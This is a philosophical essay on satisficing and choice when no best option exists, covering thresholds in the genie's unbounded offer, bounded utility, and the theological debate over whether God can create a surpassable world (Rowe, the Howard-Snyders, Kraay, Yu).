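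Thresholds based on rank, such as the top tenth, fail even when the options' values have a ceiling, because rank ignores the size of the values. If option *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n*, option 1,000,000 is a millionth below the ceiling of 1, but infinitely many options are better and only 999,999 are worse. A top tenth does exist if the options have probabilities that add up to 1. Quantilizers, a proposed design for artificial agents, rank options this way.

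Barberà and colleagues also prove an equivalence that holds only for finite sets. Choosing from the top *k* options allows the same choices as taking the best of a large enough group of options. With 100 options, for example, the best of any 81 must be in the top 20, since only 19 were left out.

With infinitely many wishes, someone who considers ten and takes the best still doesn't get one of the top million. But they avoid the nine lowest, because the chosen wish beats nine others. So a rule that an option must beat at least nine others passes the test, because it counts from the bottom of the list instead of the top. The rule is still a poor guide, because if the genie grants wishes in thousandths of a unit, it permits the tenth-lowest wish, which is worth only 0.01.

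### The size of the next gain

Many people stop improving something when the next step would add too little to matter, say less than 0.01. This rule only compares one option with the next, so it doesn't need a best option or an upper limit.

In the genie's offer, each step adds one unit, so the rule never permits stopping. If each step adds a thousandth of a unit instead, the rule permits even the first wish. Whether the rule permits everything or nothing therefore depends on how finely the genie divides the wishes, which hardly seems relevant to whether a wish is good enough.

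When option *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n*, moving from option *n* to the next adds 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)). This gain first drops below 0.01 at option 10, where it is 1/110. But option 10 is worth 0.9 and the ceiling is 1, so a chooser who stops there gives up 0.1, ten times the margin in the rule. Each remaining step is small, but there are infinitely many of them, and together they add up to 0.1.

The rule can be much more misleading. Let option *n* be worth ln *n*, the natural logarithm of *n*, which grows ever more slowly but without limit. Going from option 99 to option 100 adds about 0.01005, and from 100 to 101 about 0.00995, so the rule permits stopping at option 100, which is worth about 4.6. But option 10,000 is worth twice as much, and option 1,000,000 is worth about 13.8. The rule passes the test, since it excludes the first 99 options and permits the rest, but someone who stops at option 100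 thinking there is little left to gain has made a mistake.

The rule probably seems sensible because steps usually have some downside. If each step subtracted 0.01 from an option's value, option 100 would be the best, with a net value of about 3.6, because going further would subtract more than it added. When steps subtract nothing, even a small gain makes the next option better.

Expressing the gain as a percentage gives the rule a stopping point in the genie's offer. If the person may stop once the next unit would add less than 1 percent, any wish for at least 101 units is permissible. But it is hard to see why 101 units should be enough when a million would have been just as easy to ask for. The percentage version also gives no stopping point for a trust that grows at a steady 3 percent, because each year's gain is 3 percent.

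A fixed amount works even worse for the trust. Suppose a fund starts with $1 million and the trustees may close it whenever the next year's growth would be less than $50,000. The first year's growth is $30,000, so they may close it at once. They may still close it after 17 years, but from year 18 onward the next year's growth is always more than $50,000, so they may not. The rule therefore permits the smallest payouts and excludes all the larger ones. This violates what Vallentyne calls value promotion, the condition that any option more valuable than a permissible one is also permissible.

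### Can rescaling supply a ceiling?

A threshold set at a fraction of the best value gives no answer for the values 1, 2, 3 and so on, because they have no upper bound. Replacing each value *n* with *n*/(*n* + 1) gives them one without changing their order. The options are then worth 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and their supremum is 1. There is still no best option, but the 90 percent rule now passes the test because it permits every option from the ninth onward, where the value is at least 9/10.

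Whether this is legitimate depends on what the numbers measure. If they only rank the options, *n*²/(*n*² + 1) is equally legitimate, and the 90 percent rule then permits every option from 3 onward. With *n*/(*n* + 1,000), it permits nothing before option 9,000. We can put the threshold almost anywhere by choosing a suitable scale, so which options are permitted depends on the scale rather than on the 90 percent figure.

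The numbers may instead measure amounts of good, such as lives saved. Rescaling them then changes what the chooser cares about. With *n*/(*n* + 1), the first person John saves counts for 1/2, and all the others he could save together count for less than 1/2. If John stopped at nine people, the next billion would together matter less than a ninth as much as those nine. Somebody might believe this, but few would accept it as a harmless change of units.

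In expected utility theory, the numbers also determine which risks are worth taking. Multiplying them all by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves every choice between gambles unchanged, but replacing *n* with *n*/(*n* + 1) changes some of them. On the original scale, a coin toss between nothing and a million units is worth 500,000 units. On the new scale it is worth slightly less than 1/2, while a single unit for certain is worth exactly 1/2. So a person who adopts the new scale should prefer one unit for certain to an even chance of a million.

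*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) discusses a more extreme gamble, the St. Petersburg game. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The paper's character Lin values money in proportion to its amount. Each possible flip adds one dollar to the expected prize (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so a version that pays out only within the first *n* flips is worth *n* dollars to Lin. The full game is better than every one of these versions, so it is worth more to Lin than any finite sum. For someone who values *x* dollars at *x*/(*x* + 1), the full game is worth about $3.25.

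Russell and Isaacs think there is something wrong with preferences like Lin's. Lin has a ticket for the game, and a stranger offers a ticket to a separate game plus $100 in exchange for it. The trip to make the trade costs $50, which seems worth paying. On arrival, Lin learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Lin's own unplayed ticket is worth more than any finite amount, so Lin refuses to trade and goes home $50 poorer. The same would have happened whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so Lin was certain to waste the money. A person who valued the unplayed ticket at $3.25 would have exchanged it for the $116.

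This is a serious reason to doubt that value rises in proportion to money without limit, and a ceiling on the value of money would prevent Lin's mistake. But Russell and Isaacs distinguish their argument from the familiar arguments for bounded utility, and the condition they defend is compatible with infinite utilities. Avoiding Lin's mistake also doesn't require any particular scale. Both *n*/(*n* + 1) and *n*/(*n* + 1,000) would prevent it, but they put the 90 percent threshold at 9 and 9,000 respectively.

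The claim that utility has a ceiling is therefore a claim about how much large amounts matter. It needs its own defence, and anyone who accepts it must also accept its consequences for gambles and for saving lives. Adopting it only to make the 90 percent rule work changes the problem, though someone who already believes it for other reasons can legitimately use the rule.

### Measuring from a starting point

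Comparisons with the other options give so little help for a more general reason. Suppose the genie grants any positive amount of well-being, including fractions of a unit. Doubling every amount on the list produces the same list and leaves the ratios between the amounts unchanged. A rule that depends only on those ratios must therefore treat a wish for one unit the same as a wish for two. The same argument works for any other positive multiplier, so the rule must permit every wish or none.

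A similar argument applies to distances if the list contains every number, negative as well as positive. Adding one to each number produces the same list with the same distances, so a rule based only on distances can't distinguish between the options either. Neither argument applies to the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, because they have a lowest member. A rule could require a wish at least a thousand times as large as the smallest one on offer, but that threshold would fall if the genie added a smaller wish, which nobody has any reason to make.

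It seems more sensible to measure from the chooser's situation before the offer. Slater mentions a view of this kind, Jamieson and Elliot's "progressive consequentialism", which judges acts by whether they make the world a better place. Every wish in the genie's offer does this, so the rule excludes only refusing to wish. A stricter version might require an improvement of at least five units. Someone who starts at 0 could then make any wish that brings them to at least 5, and someone who starts at 20 could make any wish that brings them to at least 25.

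A rule such as "five units more than I have now" compares the result with the starting point, not with the other options. In *Acting and satisficing*, Tenenbaum suggests distinguishing absolute levels from maximizing by requiring that the level stay the same when a better option replaces one of those available. The five-unit rule meets this requirement, but a percentage of the best does not, because improving the best option raises the level. Once the starting point is known, the five-unit rule acts as an absolute threshold, so it can be set too high for any option to meet. If the values approach 1 and the person starts at 0, no option is five units better.

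The table applies each rule to three series of values. The entry *n* ≥ 10 means the rule permits option 10 and every later one. A waiting case also has the option "never", which is worth 0 and fails every rule in the table except the one about the next gain. That rule doesn't apply to it because no day comes after "never".

| Rule | Values 1, 2, 3, … | Values ln *n* | Values 1 − 1/*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
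| At least 90 percent of the best, or of the supremum | None | None | *n* ≥ 10 |
| Within 0.01 of the best, or of the supremum | None | None | *n* ≥ 100 |
| In the top ten, or the top fifth | None | None | None |
| Better than at least nine other options | *n* ≥ 10 | *n* ≥ 10 | *n* ≥ 10 |
| Next gain below 0.01 | None | *n* ≥ 100 | *n* ≥ 10 |
| At least 90 percent of the supremum, after replacing each value *v* with *v*/(*v* + 1) | *n* ≥ 9 | *n* ≥ 8,104 | *n* ≥ 6 |
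| Better than a starting point of 0 | All | *n* ≥ 2 | *n* ≥ 2 |
| At least 5 units better than a starting point of 0 | *n* ≥ 5 | *n* ≥ 149 | None |

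## Can a fixed level of good enough settle the choice?

Under an absolute threshold, *T*, every option worth at least *T* is permissible. If a person needs a million units of well-being to flourish, a wish for at least that many is good enough, whatever else the genie offers.

Better options don't raise this threshold, so it avoids the main problem with comparative rules. It doesn't need a scale of value either. Tenenbaum sets the threshold with a benchmark option, which need not be available. An option is good enough if it is at least as good as the benchmark. If the benchmark is a long life in good health, anyone who can rank a wish against that life can apply the rule. Replacing each value *n* with *n*/(*n* + 1) changes the benchmark's number along with all the others, so the same wishes pass.

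### Whether any option passes

Some option meets a threshold *T* if the options' values have no upper bound, or if their supremum (least upper bound) is above *T*. If every option fell short of *T*, then *T* would be an upper bound, which is impossible in the first case and contradicts the supremum in the second. If the supremum is below *T*, no option passes. If it equals *T*, an option would have to reach the supremum to pass, which would make it the best option, so none passes when no option is best. For example, when option *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n*, the supremum is 1, so a threshold of 0.9 permits some options but a threshold of 1 permits none.

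In a no-best case, a threshold that permits one option permits infinitely many. Each option that passes is followed by a better one that also passes, and because the ranking is transitive, this series never returns to an earlier option. The threshold can exclude the options below it, but those that remain form another no-best case. A person who needs at least a million units still has to name a number, and the threshold gives no reason to choose one passing number over another.

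A complete rule also has to cover choices where no outcome is good enough. In *When Enough Is Not Enough*, Weber (2025) describes a standard satisficing rule under which an act is permissible if its outcome is good enough or as good as possible. The second condition is meant to cover these choices, but it works only if one of the outcomes is best. The aid worker discussed earlier has a threshold of 100, but the village cannot get past 50. If the worker can bring the village to any level below 50 but not to 50 itself, no outcome is good enough and none is as good as possible, so the rule permits nothing.

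Near-optimality makes a better fallback. If no option reaches *T*, the values are bounded above, so they have a least upper bound, and some option comes within any chosen margin of that bound. With a margin of 1, the aid worker would have to raise the village to at least 49. This two-part rule always permits something, as long as there are options and their values are ordinary numbers. Near-optimality fails only when the values have no upper bound, and then some option reaches the threshold. Unlike the threshold, the fallback needs a unit of value.

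The comparative standard has to be a fallback, not an extra requirement. Tucker mentions a hybrid rule in *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)* under which an option must both reach a fixed level and come close enough to the best. In the genie's offer, this rule permits no wish, because none comes close to the best.

### Wanting enough and wanting as much as possible

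Tucker contrasts satisficing with motivated submaximization with an example in which Suzy and Mary each ask the genie for a billion units. Mary, the motivated submaximizer, settles for a billion only because there is no largest wish. Suzy, the satisficer, just wants to have at least a billion.

Suzy must also want a billion units purely for their own sake. Someone might learn to be content with enough because contented people have the best lives overall. Tucker doesn't count this as satisficing, since the person's ultimate aim is still the best life.

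On Tucker's account, a countervailing consideration allows Mary to settle. This is a reason that opposes her aim and is independent of it. In an ordinary choice, the reason might be that the best option would violate somebody's rights. In the genie's offer, it is supposed to be that there is no best option.

Tucker concludes that no-best cases support Mary's kind of choice but not Suzy's. The lack of a best option is distinct from well-being, so it can't be a reason to want a particular amount of well-being for its own sake. It can only give someone who wants more a reason to settle for less. Tucker adds that if you want your life to be as good as it can be, the best way to pursue that is to name some very high number, which is better than refusing the offer. Sorensen could reply that you could always have named a higher one. Tucker answers that in this situation a better option need not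 be a more appropriate choice.

The conclusion about Suzy seems right, since a generous genie gives nobody a reason to have modest wants. The conclusion about Mary is harder to defend. Kraay (2021), in *Is motivated submaximization good enough for God?*, examines it for a creator who has no best world to create. An all-knowing creator would know that no best world exists, so aiming at one would seem irrational. Mary has the same problem, because "as much as she can get" doesn't refer to any amount. She could sensibly aim to get more rather than less, but that aim gives her a reason to raise every number she thinks of.

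Kraay also doubts that the lack of a best option is independent of the good in question. Tucker's definitions strengthen this doubt, because under them a reason counts against an option only if it doesn't also justify choosing that option. The lack of a best wish justifies asking for a billion and one just as much as it justifies asking for a billion, so it doesn't count against the larger wish.

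Tucker also holds that motivated submaximization can be appropriate only if something matters besides how much good each option contains. The lack of a best option concerns only those amounts, so someone could believe that nothing matters except the amount of well-being in each option and still permit a wish for a billion, because the amounts have no maximum.

Kraay's main objection is that a consideration counts as "countervailing" only if it justifies settling for less. Sorensen denies that anything justifies settling for less in the case of the genie's offer, so Tucker needs a further argument against Sorensen.

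### Reasons that don't require anything

Tucker's defense of Suzy may fit the genie's offer better than the account of Mary does. It relies on a distinction between reasons that require and reasons that justify, which Tucker adapts from the philosopher Joshua Gert. Unless outweighed, a reason with requiring strength makes it inappropriate not to choose an option, while a reason with justifying strength makes it appropriate to choose it. Tucker suggests that the pleasure of a snack justifies eating it. If that pleasure only justifies eating the snack, a person may decline it without having any reason not to eat it.

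Tucker then proposes a principle called Asymmetry. When an option is not good enough, the fact that another is better both justifies and requires choosing the better one. When an option is good enough, that fact justifies choosing the better one but does not require it. Tucker takes "good enough" to mean that the person flourishes. If nine million units are enough for a person to flourish, they may choose either nine million or nine million and one.

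Critics of satisficing deny that merely justifying reasons exist. Shelly Kagan, for instance, finds them hard to imagine. But suppose some wish is permissible when the genie makes his offer, and that nothing opposes the reason to ask for more, as Tucker's definitions suggest. Then that reason can't always have requiring strength, because if it did, no wish would be permissible. So anyone who rejects Sorensen's conclusion has some reason to accept merely justifying reasons, whether or not they share Suzy's modest wants.

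This argument doesn't show at what point a person still has a reason to ask for more but is no longer required to. That point might be where the person flourishes, as Asymmetry says, or it might be a single unit. Asymmetry also needs a fallback for cases where no option reaches the threshold. If a person needs two units to flourish and the options' values only approach 1, every option is below the threshold, and the person is required to give up each one for a better one. No option is then permissible unless the lack of a best option counts as an excuse after all.

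### The worse ice cream

Tenenbaum presents a dilemma for anyone who wants to state a satisficing rule. A general rule would let people take any good-enough option in any choice, simply because it is good enough. Suppose a shop sells two ice creams that differ only in quality, not in price or calories. If the worse one is good enough, the rule lets a customer take it for no other reason, which Tenenbaum finds extremely implausible.

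A restricted rule would let people settle only in certain circumstances. Suppose a customer has already bought the worse ice cream and is leaving when a delivery of the better one arrives. The shop gives refunds without asking questions, but it still seems fine for the customer to leave with the worse one.

But a maximizer can reach the same verdict as the restricted rule. Going back takes time and effort, so leaving may be best overall, even if it means eating the worse ice cream. Tenenbaum notes that a maximizer could also explain settling as a better method than calculating every time, or as the result of preferences too imprecise to determine a single stopping point. If a satisficing rule is right only for reasons like these, it is just useful advice for maximizers. Tenenbaum calls a satisficing rule "proper" if its correctness doesn't depend on how well it serves maximizing.

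These explanations don't work in the genie's offer:

- Settling saves no time or effort, because every number is equally easy to name. If naming longer numbers took enough effort, one wish might be best, and it would no longer be a no-best case.
- The person's preferences are precise, since of any two wishes the larger is better.
- No method of settling is best. A method that leads to a wish for a billion does better than one that leads to a wish for a million, but worse than one that leads to a wish for a trillion.

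A maximizer therefore can't explain a wish for a billion as the best thing to do overall. If a person may choose any option worth at least *T* when no option is best, this permission is a proper satisficing rule in Tenenbaum's sense. It also avoids the problem with the ice cream, because one of the two ice creams is best and the rule doesn't apply. (Tenenbaum's own case for proper satisficing is different and concerns long projects with vague goals.)

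One drawback of this restricted rule is that, like other views that allow settling only when no option is best, it breaks the Chernoff condition. The general rule satisfies that condition, because whether an option reaches *T* doesn't depend on the other options, but it permits choosing the worse ice cream. The restricted rule seems easier to accept, because the customer can have the best ice cream, whereas there is no best wish to choose.

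### Giving up good for nothing

The best-known objection to satisficing comes from Ben Bradley (2006), who argues that it permits the gratuitous prevention of good. Slater discusses a case from Joe Horton that shows the problem. Two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can do nothing, or you can let your arms be crushed and save either one child or both. The sacrifice is so great that you may do nothing. But if you are going to make it, saving only one child seems clearly wrong. A satisficing rule permits saving only one if that reaches the threshold.

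Weber states a principle that forbids such choices: an act is impermissible if some alternative has a better outcome and is no more burdensome. In the genie's offer, there is always a larger wish that is better and no more burdensome, so the principle forbids every wish. The rule Weber defends includes this principle, so that rule permits no wish either, unlike the simpler requirement that the ratio of good to burden be high enough.

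Even if larger wishes are more burdensome, the rule may still forbid every wish. Weber's full rule also forbids an act if a more burdensome alternative would produce enough extra good to justify the extra burden. Suppose each extra digit in a wish takes the same small effort and makes the wish ten times as large. Adding enough digits to any wish then produces as much extra good per unit of effort as the rule could require, so every wish is still forbidden. Weber notes that a series of duties like this can require any level of burden, and here the series has no end.

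When no option is best, every choice gives up some good, often for no reason. This is equally true of someone who chooses without a threshold, so it can't be an objection to thresholds in particular. In Horton's case, a rescuer who saves both children does all the good they could have done with the same sacrifice, which nobody facing the genie can do.

Bradley's objection still applies to losses that the chooser could have avoided. When the values have a ceiling, the chooser could have avoided nearly all of the loss. Suppose a guest may take any share of a cake short of the whole, nobody else wants any, and more is always better. The guest has to leave at least a crumb but has no reason to leave half. A threshold of half a cake permits taking only half, while a near-optimality rule with a small margin doesn't. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject a fixed threshold well below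 the ceiling, at least when taking more has no downside.

What remains of the objection is harder to turn into a rule when there is no ceiling on how good the options can be. A rule against turning down a *much* better option that is just as easy to get would forbid every wish, because some other wish is always better by more than the rule allows. We can still criticize a particular choice by comparing it with a particular alternative, and the criticism is more serious when the gap is larger.

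### Stopping just above the threshold

If the threshold is a million units of well-being, the rule permits someone to ask for a million and one, even when they could just as easily ask for a trillion. In reply to Bradley, Tucker argues that this person does have a reason for the choice, because a very large amount of well-being is a strong reason to choose any option that contains it.

Henden's *Is Genuine Satisficing Rational?* (2006) explains why critics find this kind of reply unconvincing. Pettit objected to Slote that a reason to choose the good-enough option is not a reason to choose it over the better one. Henden concludes that it is always irrational to choose an option when you know of a particular better option. This fairly criticizes the wish for a million and one, but it applies equally to a wish for a trillion, since a quadrillion is better still. Henden's condition therefore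 leads back to Sorensen's dilemma.

The wish makes sense for Suzy if all she wants is to flourish and a million units are enough for that. It makes little sense for Mary, who wants as much as she can get. Passing a million has no special importance for her, and she could have had far more for the same effort. A fixed threshold can make her wish permissible, but it can't explain why she would stop there.

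Even in Mary's case, it would be odd to call the choice morally wrong, since she is the only one who loses by it. Slater makes a similar point about someone who buys lemonade even though cola would have made them happier. Calling a choice morally wrong is less odd when other people bear the loss.

### When the benefits go to other people

John, from the earlier example, can save any number of people from starvation by naming that number. Suppose that the number of starving people is unlimited and that he may stop at a million because that meets the threshold. His own contentment doesn't excuse stopping there, just as it didn't excuse the founder of the trust.

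Tucker's standard for good enough doesn't help here. A person who is already flourishing may have little need for another unit of well-being, which gives us a reason to set a threshold for one person's well-being. But the million-and-first person needs food just as badly as the first did. If each life matters equally, it is hard to justify setting the threshold at a million lives rather than a thousand or a billion.

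However, infinitely many people starve whatever number John says, even though for each of them some larger number would have saved them. If he stops at a million when he could have said a billion, 999 million people die whom he could have saved without giving anything up. If he had said a billion, others could still object that a larger number would have saved them, but those 999 million would be alive. So John has a strong reason to prefer the larger of any two numbers he considers, and reaching the threshold doesn't weaken that reason.

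The threshold might still help decide when to blame John. Weber takes moral permissibility to be about when blame is appropriate, and separates this from what a person has most reason to do overall. On this view, John could be blameless for stopping at a billion even though he had a reason to go higher. We would still have to explain why blame ends at a billion rather than at some other number.

A fixed threshold can also permit wrongful killing, as the 90 percent rule did in Mulgan's trolley case. Suppose John has two machines, each of which saves any number of people he names. The green machine harms nobody, but the red machine also kills a bystander. If the threshold is a net million lives saved, John may use the red machine to save 1,000,001 people. This is clearly wrong, even though he could always have named a larger number, because the green machine would have saved the same people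 without killing anyone. Slater points out that a maximizing consequentialist can at least defend a killing by saying that it leads to the best result, but John can't.

The problem affects any rule based only on the total number of lives. Using the red machine to save *n* + 1 people results in the same total as using the green machine to save *n*. Such a rule must permit both or neither, so if it permits any use of the green machine, it also permits a killing. Maximizing avoids this in an ordinary choice. If both machines had the same upper limit, the green machine at its limit would save one more life, on balance, than the red machine could, and a maximizer would have to use it. Without a limit, anyone who wants to permit saving some number of people but forbid the killing has to consider how John saves people as well as how many he saves.

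## Is there a highest standard one could hold?

Someone who insists on saving at least a billion lives has a stricter standard than someone who stops at a million. If a stricter standard is a better one, and there is always a stricter one, then anyone who sets a threshold could have set a better one. Choosing a threshold would then raise the same problem as choosing an option.

The fullest debate about this question is in the philosophy of religion, because many theists believe both that God is perfectly good and that God could always have created a better world. In *Can God be Free?*, Rowe (2002) argues that these beliefs conflict. His argument depends on the principle that if an all-knowing being creates a world when it could have created a better one, a morally better being is possible. If there is no best world, this applies to every such creator, so none is perfectly good.

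The dilemma argument concludes that every choice is wrong, but Rowe allows that creating a lesser world might violate no duty. He claims instead that whoever does so falls short of the best possible being, because they knowingly did less good than they could have. *God and Infinite Hierarchies of Creatable Worlds* (2006) notes that Rowe admitted he was far from proving the principle.

*William L. Rowe's A Priori Argument for Atheism* (Kraay 2005) divides the principle into two steps. If a better outcome was possible, so was a better action, and if a better action was possible, the agent could have been better. Thomas Morris doubts the second step. He isn't convinced that someone who gives you ten dollars you don't need must be a better person than someone who gives you five. Kraay replies that the creator passed up infinitely many better actions, and the step needs only one of them to have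 shown a better character.

### Jove, Juno and Thor

In *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World*, Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1994) challenge Rowe with a story. Jove is good, all-powerful and all-knowing, and wants to create a world. He first rules out the unacceptable ones, such as worlds where some lives are not worth living or where some horror serves no greater good. He numbers the rest 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the worst upward. Then he builds a device to pick a number at random, and it creates world 777. Jove could have created a better world, but the Howard-Snyders argue, by comparing him with some rivals, that no possible creator is morally better than he is.

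A creator who made nothing would be no better than Jove, since any acceptable world is preferable to an empty one. Juno uses a device identical to Jove's and gets world 999, which is better than his, but only by luck. The Howard-Snyders compare two drunk drivers, one of whom kills a child while the other gets home safely. Even if the first driver deserves a harsher punishment, it doesn't follow that he is a worse person. Rowe agrees that Jove and Juno are morally equal.

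Thor creates world 888 without using a device. If creating a better world than Jove's made Thor better than Jove, Thor would also be better than Juno, who is Jove's equal. But Thor's world is worse than Juno's. So if Thor is morally better, it must be for some other reason, perhaps his attitude. We would think more of a parent who chose a school on its merits than of one who left the choice to chance.

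The Howard-Snyders answer that Jove could have started by reasoning as Thor did. World 888 is better than 777, 999 is better than 888, and 1,099 is better than 999. If Jove keeps reasoning this way, he will never create anything. The parent doesn't have this problem, because the list of schools ends.

Yu (2014) points out in *The Creation of a Surpassable World* that our willingness to excuse Jove depends heavily on his initial screening. Suppose two truck drivers forget to have their brakes checked, and only one has an accident. We are fairly willing to judge them equally if the accident kills a dog, but less willing if it kills five children. Likewise, we can easily excuse Jove for his bad luck when every world the device could pick is good. If the device could have picked a world so miserable that its inhabitants preferred death, and did, Jove's lack of control over the number would be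 a poor excuse.

A standard can sound demanding and still allow worlds with very little good in them. The Howard-Snyders suggest that all of Jove's acceptable worlds might be "Adams worlds", named after the philosopher Robert Adams. In an Adams world, every creature is at least as happy as it could have been in any other world, and no creature would have been better off never existing. Grover (2003) observes in *This world, 'Adams worlds', and the best of all possible worlds* that every lifeless world meets both conditions, because it contains no creatures. Unless Jove also requires life, world 1 might contain only rock.

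### Thor's higher standard

In *The Problem of No Best World*, Rowe (1994) replies that Thor and Jove differ morally. Jove is prepared to settle for world 777 and Thor is not, so Thor has a higher standard, which is a reason to think he is morally better.

In *The Real Problem of No Best World*, Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1996) ask why Thor would accept world 888 but nothing lower. His reason would not make him better than Jove if it were vanity, a fondness for the number 888, or something Jove had already used in his screening. Most importantly, Thor's reason for rejecting 777 must not also be a reason for rejecting 888. If he rejects 887 because 888 is better, he should also reject 888 because 889 is better. He will create nothing if he applies this reasoning consistently, and he is irrational if he applies it only to worlds below 888.

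Someone might defend Rowe by saying that there are infinitely many respectable standards, each higher than the last. Whichever one Jove adopts, Thor could then adopt a higher one. For this to work, according to the Howard-Snyders, Thor's standard must meet four constraints:

1. It divides the worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones.
2. It is a reasonable standard that a morally good being might well use.
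3. A being can follow it, without following a higher one, and not be irrational.
4. There is a higher standard, which rejects some of the worlds this one accepts, and another higher than that, and so on without end.

The Howard-Snyders give four examples of standards that seem to meet the first three constraints. One rejects any world with lives not worth living, another any world with gratuitous suffering, a third any world with lives less happy and fulfilled than they could be, and the fourth any world without sentient, rational beings. The standard about gratuitous suffering seems higher than the one about lives not worth living, but they see no reason to think that the series of higher standards continues forever. If it ends, we can suppose that Jove uses the highest standard, so Thor can't have a higher one.

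Thor might also have no reason for his cutoff. If he picks 888 arbitrarily as his minimum, he does nothing morally different from Jove. If compassion or perfectionism drives him to it, he is acting in line with some standard, even one he doesn't have in mind, and the same constraints apply to that standard. The Howard-Snyders accept that Thor would be morally better if infinitely many standards met the first three constraints. Their defence of Jove therefore depends on there being a highest standard that meets them.

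The Howard-Snyders' examples of standards can't all be ranked from lowest to highest. A lifeless world meets the standard of having no lives that are not worth living but fails the standard of having rational beings, and a crowded, miserable world does the reverse, so neither standard is stricter than the other. This doesn't harm their argument, since Jove could apply all four standards at once and needs only a combination that no reasonable standard surpasses.

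### A regress of standards

Kraay gives some reasons to doubt that there is a highest standard. Many of the features that make a world good come in degrees. Richard Swinburne, for example, argues that any world would be better with a few more conscious beings who enjoyed it, provided they lived far enough away not to disturb the others. This is a common argument that there is no best world, but it also suggests an endless series of standards. One could reject every world with fewer than a million such beings, or fewer than a billion, and so on. If there is a highest standard, all the standards beyond some level must be immoral, frivolous or irrational. Kraay finds it hard to see why they would be, but doesn't claim to have proved that they aren't.

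Yu argues that anyone who believes there is no best world has to accept that there is no highest standard. We judge worlds by things like happiness and virtue, and there is no best world because no world can have a maximum amount of them. Standards for worlds are based on the same things, so for any standard there is a higher one.

Jove would then have to choose a standard before he could choose a world. He might use his device for this too, but he would first have to number the standards. He would need a second standard to decide which standard was number 1, just as he needed a standard to decide which world was number 1. There would be no highest second standard either, so he would need a third, and so on. Yu concludes that choosing a standard is as difficult as choosing a world.

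In the genie's offer, the problem repeats for thresholds. For every wish there is a threshold that permits that wish and all larger ones. These thresholds have the same order as the wishes, and there is no largest wish, so there is no highest threshold.

But the Howard-Snyders need only a highest standard among those that meet their first three constraints, and their third constraint gives them a better reply than the one they made. Suppose Thor requires at least a million happy people because more happy people are better. This is also a reason to require a million and one, so it is irrational for him to stop at a million, or at any other number chosen for this reason. All such standards therefore fail the third constraint, and the Howard-Snyders don't have to find a level at which they become unreasonable. But if Thor requires every life to be worth living, his reason for that standard gives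 him no reason to require anything more.

This reply would also exclude many fixed thresholds. If somebody sets a threshold of a million units of well-being only because a million is a lot, the same reason supports a threshold of two million. The threshold is easier to defend if something important happens at a million units, such as the person beginning to flourish.

Yu considers a similar defence, which appeals to properties that don't come in degrees. A person is either pregnant or not, and perhaps some property of worlds is also all-or-nothing. A standard requiring that property might be the highest. Yu answers that anyone who denies that there is a best world can't use this defence. If the property is suitable for screening worlds, it should also be suitable for ranking them, and a world that had it could then count as unsurpassable.

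I don't think this answer works, because a ranking can take account of both kinds of property. Suppose that any world in which every life is worth living is better than any world in which some lives are not, and that within each group, a world with more happy people is better. This ranking uses an all-or-nothing property, but there is still no best world, because one could always add another happy person.

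So there can be a highest reasonable standard even if there is no best world, though this doesn't show that such a standard exists. A standard requiring that every life be worth living and that there be at least ten people would be stricter than one requiring only that every life be worth living. Yu's regress begins only if a good creator could reasonably adopt that stricter standard, or the standards in some other ever-stricter series.

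Kraay argues that Jove is surpassable even if he has the highest standard. Odin uses the same standard as Jove, but creates the world numbered one higher than the one Jove's device picks. Odin therefore always does better. If Jove creates world 777, for example, Odin creates world 778. The Howard-Snyders could object that Odin never creates world 1 and so must have a different standard. Kraay replies that a standard determines which worlds are acceptable, while adding one is a way of choosing among them.

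Odin's reason for adding one is equally a reason for adding two, the same defect the Howard-Snyders found in Thor's reasoning. Kraay replies to this kind of objection that Odin only has to be better than Jove, not perfect.

### Does chance help?

Jove's device is supposed to give every acceptable world an equal chance, but no ordinary probability distribution can do this. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probability of getting one of a list of mutually exclusive results is the sum of their separate probabilities, even if the list is infinite. If every world had a one-in-a-million chance, the first two million worlds would have a total probability of 2, but no probability can exceed 1. Any other positive chance leads to the same problem. If every world had a probability of zero, the total would be zero, when it has to be 1.

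A fair device therefore requires an unusual theory of probability. One such theory gives each number an infinitesimal chance, greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity* discusses the problem under the name "God's lottery" and says it involves our most basic intuitions about probability and infinity.

Gwiazda's *Remarks on Jove and Thor* (2008) uses infinitesimal chances to compare the two creators. Only 888 of the infinitely many numbers are no larger than Thor's, so Jove's device has only an infinitesimal chance of picking one of them. Jove is therefore almost certain to create a better world than Thor, and Gwiazda concludes that Jove is morally better.

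By the same reasoning, Jove has grounds to reject whatever number the device picks. If it picks 777, pushing the button again will almost certainly produce a larger number. The same is true of any other result, so Jove will always have a reason to try again if he is allowed to. If he and Juno each know only their own number, each should be almost certain that the other's is larger, although they can't both be right.

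A lottery with unequal chances needs only ordinary probabilities. Suppose world *n* is worth *n*, and a device picks world 2^*k* with probability 1/2^*k*, so it picks world 2 half the time, world 4 a quarter of the time, and so on. This is the St. Petersburg game with worlds as prizes. Its expected value is infinite, so by that measure it is better than choosing any particular world.

However, a lottery with the same chances and doubled prizes is better whatever the value of *k* turns out to be. Doubling the prizes again improves it further, so there is no best lottery either. (Both expected values are infinite, which is why we have to compare the lotteries result by result.)

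The original lottery is also less attractive than its expected value makes it seem. It picks a better world than Thor's 888 only if *k* is at least 10, which has a 1 in 512 chance of happening. Simply choosing world 129 would do better than the lottery 127 times out of 128. Any ordinary lottery over the whole numbers has some number that it exceeds less than 1 percent of the time. Choosing a lottery therefore largely decides how high the result is likely to be, and that choice is as arbitrary as choosing a world.

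The Howard-Snyders discuss another creator, Jac, who discards the worse half of the acceptable worlds before using the device. If this is a good idea, so is discarding the worse half of what remains, and Jac never creates anything. However, the infinite list 1, 2, 3 and so on has no worse half. With an ordinary lottery, Jac could instead discard the lowest results that make up half the probability, but would still have to decide when to stop, much as the designer of a quantilizer has to decide which top fraction to use.

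Kraay (2008) points out in *Can God Choose a World at Random?* that any random procedure can be improved by adding one to its result. If there is no best procedure, choosing a procedure on its merits never ends, and choosing one at random requires another random procedure.

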